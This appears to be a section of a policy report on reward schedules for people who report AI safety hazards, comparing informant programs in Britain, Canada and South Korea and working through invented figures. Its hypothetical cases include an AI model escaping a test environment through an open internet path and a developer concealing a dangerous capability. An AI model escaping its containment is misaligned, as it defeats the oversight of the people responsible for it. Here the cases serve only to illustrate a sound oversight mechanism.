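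They go further and recommend against making internal reporting easier at all. This makes sense if top managers are committing the crime, as they are in that part of the model. It would be bad advice for an AI company that doesn't know its test environment has a hole, because the people who can close the hole need to hear about it quickly.

An AI reward program could give employees credit for reporting internally without requiring it. If an employee also warned the regulator on the same day, the company could still fix the problem but would gain little by paying for silence. A smaller penalty for prompt repair would also give managers less reason to hide defects from their staff. In the earlier example, if a report cost $1 million instead of $3 million, the manager would keep sharing information until the chance of a report reached about 38 percent.

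## How could the three measures be combined in one reward schedule?

Several authorities outside the United States already pay informants based on some mixture of the penalty, the harm and the usefulness of the report. Most of them either cap the reward or let an official choose the amount.

### Capped and discretionary awards

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) pays people who expose cartels. According to the CMA's *Rewards for information about cartels* (2014), the amount depends on what the CMA achieved with the information, how much harm the report helped to stop or reveal, and the effort and risk it took to provide it. These factors cover harm, information and something close to the personal cost of reporting, but the CMA doesn't use a formula to combine them. It gives informants a rough, non-binding indication of the amount early on and pays only when the investigation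 ends.

The securities regulator in British Columbia sets a maximum reward for each type of enforcement result. DLA Piper's *The BCSC introduces new whistleblower program offering monetary rewards* (2023) gives the limit as C$25,000 for information that leads to an order halting trade and C$250,000 for a settlement. An order that stops investors from buying a fraudulent stock may do more good than a settlement after they have lost their money, but the maximum reward for the order is a tenth as large. The program's advantage is that it can pay while a case is still going on.

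Ontario pays informants a share of the sanctions, but it can pay up to C$1.5 million even if it never collects them, according to IAS Plus' *15-601, OSC Policy*. Such a rule would have helped the informant whose SEC award came to zero because the agency hadn't collected any money.

South Korea's law on public-interest reports comes closest to a combined schedule. *Anti-Corruption 2025* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) describes three separate payments. An informant can receive up to 30 percent of the money the state recovers, or an award for preventing a loss or serving the public interest. People who suffer because of a report can also claim relief money for legal costs, medical treatment, relocation and wages lost to retaliation.

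| Program | What sets the amount | Upper limit | If the authority collects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, cartels | An official's judgment | £250,000 | Payment possible |
| British Columbia, securities | Type of enforcement result | C$500,000 for several results | Payment possible |
| Ontario, securities | 5–15% of sanctions | C$1.5 million, or C$5 million if it collects over C$10 million | Up to C$1.5 million |
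| South Korea, public-interest award | Benefit to the public | KRW 500 million (under $400,000) | Payment possible |

All of these caps except Ontario's higher limit are worth less than the $2 million that the AI employee in the worked example would lose.

The published results are modest. BCSC (2026) announced British Columbia's first award, of C$25,000, in June, two and a half years after the program began. Ontario has paid more than C$10 million in total, including C$1.5 million to an insider whose information about early-stage misconduct helped the regulator protect investors from further harm (OSC). South Korea's anti-corruption commission announced KRW 404 million (roughly $300,000) in public-interest awards for 2023 (The Asia Business Daily, *The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission Awards 404 Million Won*). The CMA publishes no figures on its rewards, but it has credited an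 informant's tip with leading to a £2.8 million fine on two makers of furniture parts (CMA).

Low caps may be part of the reason. According to *The Inside Track* (Lockhart, 2024), an interview study of officials, lawyers and whistleblowers in four countries, South Korea's program of rewards for reporting cartels produced fewer than ten reports in its first four years. The government raised the maximum reward from $19,000 in 2002 to $2.8 million in 2012, and the country became one of the most active enforcers against cartels. Some scholars give the larger rewards much of the credit, though other things could also have changed over that decade.

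Senior officials at the North American programs told Lockhart that they wanted the power to make discretionary awards. Some of their best information had helped investigations without leading to any recovery, and they had no way to pay for it.

### An illustrative schedule

An AI program could fix some of these amounts in advance. The schedule below is an illustration with invented figures:

reward = fixed payment × 0.75^d + 30 percent of any penalty collected

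The fixed payment is $250,000, $2 million or $10 million, depending on the severity of the hazard. The informant receives it once investigators have verified the report and confirmed that it contains information new to them. The letter d is the number of years the informant delayed without a good reason, and each of those years reduces the remaining fixed payment by a quarter.

Grading severity is a rough way to measure harm without estimating how much the report changed the odds of an accident. The requirement that the information be new and verified comes from the bug bounties.

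Three hypothetical reports can illustrate the schedule. In the first, a developer skips a safety test that its published framework promised, and a regulator fines it $1 million. In the second, managers intend to use a test environment that they know has an open path to the internet. Nobody has broken a rule, but an employee tells the regulator, which persuades the managers to close the path. In the third, a developer hides a dangerous capability that the law required it to disclose, and pays a $15 million fine.

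| Report | Fixed payment | 30% of the penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped test, $1 million fine | $250,000 | $300,000 | $550,000 |
| Foreseen escape, no fine | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Foreseen escape, reported a year late | $7.5 million | $0 | $7.5 million |
| Concealed capability, $15 million fine | $2 million | $4.5 million | $6.5 million |

The fixed payment is also more certain, because investigators can verify a hazard long before a court decides a case. If the employee has a 60 percent chance of payment within a year, the reporting threshold for a $2 million loss is $2 million × 1.05 ÷ 0.6, or $3.5 million, instead of $12.2 million. A risk-averse employee with $5 million in savings and future earnings would need about $4.2 million under the earlier assumption about wealth. The 60 percent chance is a generous assumption, and a regulator without access to the model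 and its logs could not verify enough reports to achieve it.

### Do the amounts work?

The $10 million award and the $7.5 million for a late report are both well above the threshold. The $550,000 for the skipped test would persuade only someone with less than about $314,000 to lose. That may be acceptable, because an auditor could also find a skipped test, and a $3.5 million payment for exposing a $1 million violation would be hard to defend.

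The concealed capability is a harder case because only $2 million of its $6.5 million reward would arrive quickly. If the employee has a 60 percent chance of receiving that $2 million within a year and a 20 percent chance of receiving the other $4.5 million after four years, the reward is worth about $1.9 million today, slightly less than the employee would lose. Without a fine, it is worth only $1.1 million. Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical employee, whose company misstates its test results but may have broken no law, would therefore probably stay silent.

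Either raising the middle payment or reducing the loss would solve this. If the law protected the employee's equity and cut the loss to $500,000, the threshold would drop to $875,000 and the middle payment would be enough without a fine. South Korea's relief money also reduces the loss, although the costs Kim and colleagues list don't include forfeited shares.

The top payment of $10 million, by contrast, could be more than a warning about the escape was worth. The earlier estimates of the harm averted by such a warning were $2 million, or $6 million if a small chance of disaster is included. The payment makes sense only if the escaped model could have done far more damage than the one that reached Hugging Face. A grader who looked at what happened in July would probably choose a lower tier.

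The gaps between the tiers also give informants a reason to wait. Suppose an engineer finds a minor hazard that would earn $250,000 and expects it to qualify for $2 million once the next model makes it worse. Waiting a year would cut that payment to $1.5 million. Even with a 20 percent risk that a colleague reports first, the expected payment is worth about $1.1 million today. The program could prevent this by moving an early report up a tier, with no cut for delay, if the hazard later proves worse.

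The penalty share needs a similar correction because the cut applies only to the fixed payment. In the skipped-test case, an employee who waits a year for a second violation could expect about $600,000 in today's money, compared with $550,000 for reporting immediately. If the cut applied to the whole reward, waiting would be worth $486,000.

### How would investigators catch a staged hazard?

A $10 million reward with no fine breaks the rule against rewards larger than the sanction. A large developer would still have little reason to stage a hazard, because a report might delay a model worth far more than the reward. A tiny company with no product to delay might be tempted to stage one, so the program should cover only developers large enough to fall under the frontier AI laws.

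A dishonest employee is a more likely threat. An engineer could open a path to the internet and have a friend on the team report it. If investigators catch a fraction c of staged hazards, and being caught costs the pair the equivalent of $5 million in lost careers and criminal punishment, staging pays when

(1 − c) × $10 million > c × $5 million

Investigators would have to catch two-thirds of staged hazards to make the scheme unprofitable. If the punishment were equivalent to $20 million, they would have to catch only a third. With the $250,000 payment and the $5 million punishment, they would have to catch about 5 percent. The program should therefore investigate the origin of a hazard most thoroughly when the payment is largest.

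At an AI company, investigators could check who changed the settings of a test environment and when, then compare those records with the informant's messages and access. They could also restore an older copy of the system to see whether the fault was already there. A dangerous model is harder to fake than an open network path, but safety researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so they can study it. Reporting such a model as a hidden danger should earn no reward.

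Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has rules that would help against a friend who reports on the engineer's behalf. Its *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion* rules out rewards for anyone who planned and started the evasion, who acts for somebody else, or who got the information from someone ineligible. It also forbids informants from encouraging a crime to gather evidence. But HMRC tells people not to investigate further, which would be impractical for an engineer whose job is to test models. The CMA's approach would suit AI better. It asks informants to make contact before they have gathered everything, so that officials can discuss which risks are worth taking.

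The program could also pay half of the fixed amount at verification and the rest a year later. That would give investigators more time and lower the $10 million promise's value to an honest employee by only about 2 percent.

### Who grades the hazard?

In British Columbia, the commission's executive director sets the award on the advice of staff, and informants cannot challenge it. Lockhart notes that American informants can appeal an agency's refusal to pay, but not the percentage it awards.

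Neither arrangement would be enough when one tier is worth five or eight times as much as the next. An agency that pays rewards from its own budget has a reason to grade reports low, and it might also play down a hazard that its inspectors missed. An independent panel with access to the model could use published examples of each tier to grade reports without knowing who sent them.

The panel would still make mistakes. If it put half the top-tier hazards in the middle tier, the average payment for them would be $6 million, still worth about $3.4 million today to someone deciding whether to report. An employee can tolerate that much error, but long disputes would do more damage because they delay payment. If an informant appeals a middle-tier decision, the program could pay the undisputed $2 million immediately.

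The developer should be able to dispute the facts, such as whether the path to the internet existed. Letting it dispute the grade as well would cause delay without much benefit, at least if the developer isn't paying the reward.

### Who pays when there is no fine?

Suppose the program pays for one top-tier report, three in the middle tier and ten in the lowest in a typical year. The fixed payments come to $18.5 million. A state that kept 70 percent of each $1 million fine would need 27 maximum fines a year to cover them. Running the program would add to the cost. Lockhart cites a calculation that the CFTC spent almost $21 million administering its program over roughly its first ten years, and a program that had to test AI models would probably cost more.

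The SEC's fund works because the sanctions that finance it are large. South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), is also considering a fund that would draw on penalties (FSC, 2026). An AI program would need either tax revenue or a yearly levy on large developers.

The program could instead charge the fixed payment to the company where the hazard was found. That would remove the joint profit from a staged hazard, since the company would lose what the informant gained. But it would punish companies that had broken no rule and encourage managers to hide defects. In the earlier example of the manager and the defect, adding $10 million to the cost of a report would make the manager keep quiet once the chance of a report passed about 4 percent, rather than 17 percent.

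A levy avoids this because each developer pays roughly the same whether or not anyone reports it, but the levy does almost nothing to prevent collusion. If five developers split the cost equally, a company that staged a hazard would pay $2 million toward a $10 million reward, so the company and the informant would still gain $8 million between them.

The fund would also need a reserve. Three top-tier reports in one year would cost $30 million, and if employees believed the fund could pay only half of what it promised, the reward needed to cover a $2 million loss would double to $7 million.

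### Who should qualify?

Most securities programs presume that compliance, audit and legal staff cannot collect a reward, although they allow exceptions, according to Lexpert's *Whistleblower programs at Canadian and U.S. securities and derivatives regulators*. Applying this presumption to AI would cause the same problem as the limits in the chip-smuggling bill.

Safety staff should therefore be eligible, but they should not be paid for everything they find. When they report a hazard and a manager fixes it, they have usually risked little, and a $10 million reward is unnecessary. The program could pay them only when managers knew about a serious hazard and failed to act, concealed it, or were about to run a test before anyone could fix it. Because this rule might tempt an employee to word a warning so mildly that managers ignore it, the employee should have to show a dated internal message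 that described the danger clearly, unless sending one would have been unsafe.

The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 shouldn't receive a reward for putting a finding in their report, because developers hire them to check compliance. HMRC doesn't reward people whom the law already requires to disclose the information, and the same rule would make sense here. But an auditor who refuses a client's demand to remove a finding could lose that client, which could be expensive. Relief money could cover the lost business without giving auditors a stake in finding something terrible.

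Outside testers should also qualify for rewards, but smaller ones. Lockhart reports that most people who received awards in Ontario did not work for the company they reported, so a program limited to employees would miss useful information. Outsiders typically lose much less by reporting, and Ontario has generally paid them five- or six-figure sums.

The schedule's lowest payment is five times OpenAI's top reward for a biology jailbreak. If outsiders could collect it for any jailbreak, they would report to the regulator instead of the company that could fix the problem. The schedule could require them to report to the developer first and go to the regulator for a reward only if the developer did not respond within a set time, or immediately if the danger was urgent.

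Rewards are hardest to set for people who helped create the hazard. The CMA normally offers cartel members immunity but no reward. In South Korea, the FSC's *Revised Rules on Whistleblower Reward and Strengthened Sanctions on Accounting Fraud* (2026) now allows accomplices in unfair trading to receive part of a reward if they did not coerce others or break the rules repeatedly over five years. Excluding everyone involved would leave few witnesses, so an engineer who skipped a test on a manager's orders should probably qualify for a reduced payment, though the manager should not.

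### The case for a simple share

All of these rules make the schedule harder to understand, and two South Korean regulators have recently simplified theirs. The FSC used to calculate rewards from a complicated set of brackets, with caps of KRW 3 billion for unfair trading and KRW 1 billion for accounting fraud. It concluded that potential informants could not predict what they might receive. In May 2026 it removed the caps and began offering up to 30 percent of the illegal gains or penalties.

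The country's competition authority followed in June. It replaced its tiered calculation with a rate of up to 10 percent of the fine and dropped a KRW 3 billion cap. The largest reward it had ever paid was about KRW 1.75 billion. Under the new rule, someone who had reported recent price-fixing among flour millers and supplied the best evidence could have received KRW 67.1 billion, or roughly $50 million, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cap on Rewards for Reporting Collusion Abolished*.

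HMRC has also moved toward paying rewards as a percentage. Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025) describes HMRC's older scheme as discretionary, with unclear criteria and usually small awards. That scheme paid about £1 million in total in the 2023/24 tax year. Since November 2025, HMRC has also offered 15 to 30 percent of the tax it collects in cases worth at least £1.5 million, although it still doesn't guarantee a reward.

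A percentage is easy to advertise, and Lockhart points out that it helps informants hire lawyers who work for a share of the award. It needs no severity panel or levy, and the reward can't exceed the fine, which makes staged violations much less tempting. It is too early to know whether the recent changes in Britain and South Korea will bring better reports.

These regulators, however, deal with tax, cartels and financial fraud, where a serious case usually ends with someone owing money. When an unfair-trading case brings no fine, the FSC can pay at most KRW 5 million (less than $4,000). A reward set only as a share of the money owed would likewise pay little or nothing to an employee who warns of an AI escape that would break no rule, however clearly the law explains the share.

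A legislature could keep most of the simplicity by adding a single fixed payment to the 30 percent share. For example, informants who report a hazard on a published list of serious dangers could receive $5 million or the penalty share, whichever is larger. The program would pay the $5 million once it verified the hazard, then add the difference later if the share was larger.

| Report | Three-tier schedule | Simple 30% share | Share or $5 million, whichever is larger |
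|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped test, $1 million fine | $550,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Foreseen escape, no fine | $10 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Concealed capability, $15 million fine | $6.5 million | $4.5 million | $5 million |

The employee who reveals the concealed capability would receive less than under the three-tier schedule but would be more likely to report. The $5 million has a 60 percent chance of being paid within a year, so it is worth about $2.9 million today, compared with $1.9 million for the $6.5 million package.

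The drawback is that informants would receive only a share of any fine for reporting a hazard that just misses the list, so they and developers would fight hardest over cases near the cutoff. The simpler schedule would still need a source of money other than fines and investigators who can detect staged hazards. But employees could estimate their likely reward, which the South Korean regulators found was impossible under their old formulas.
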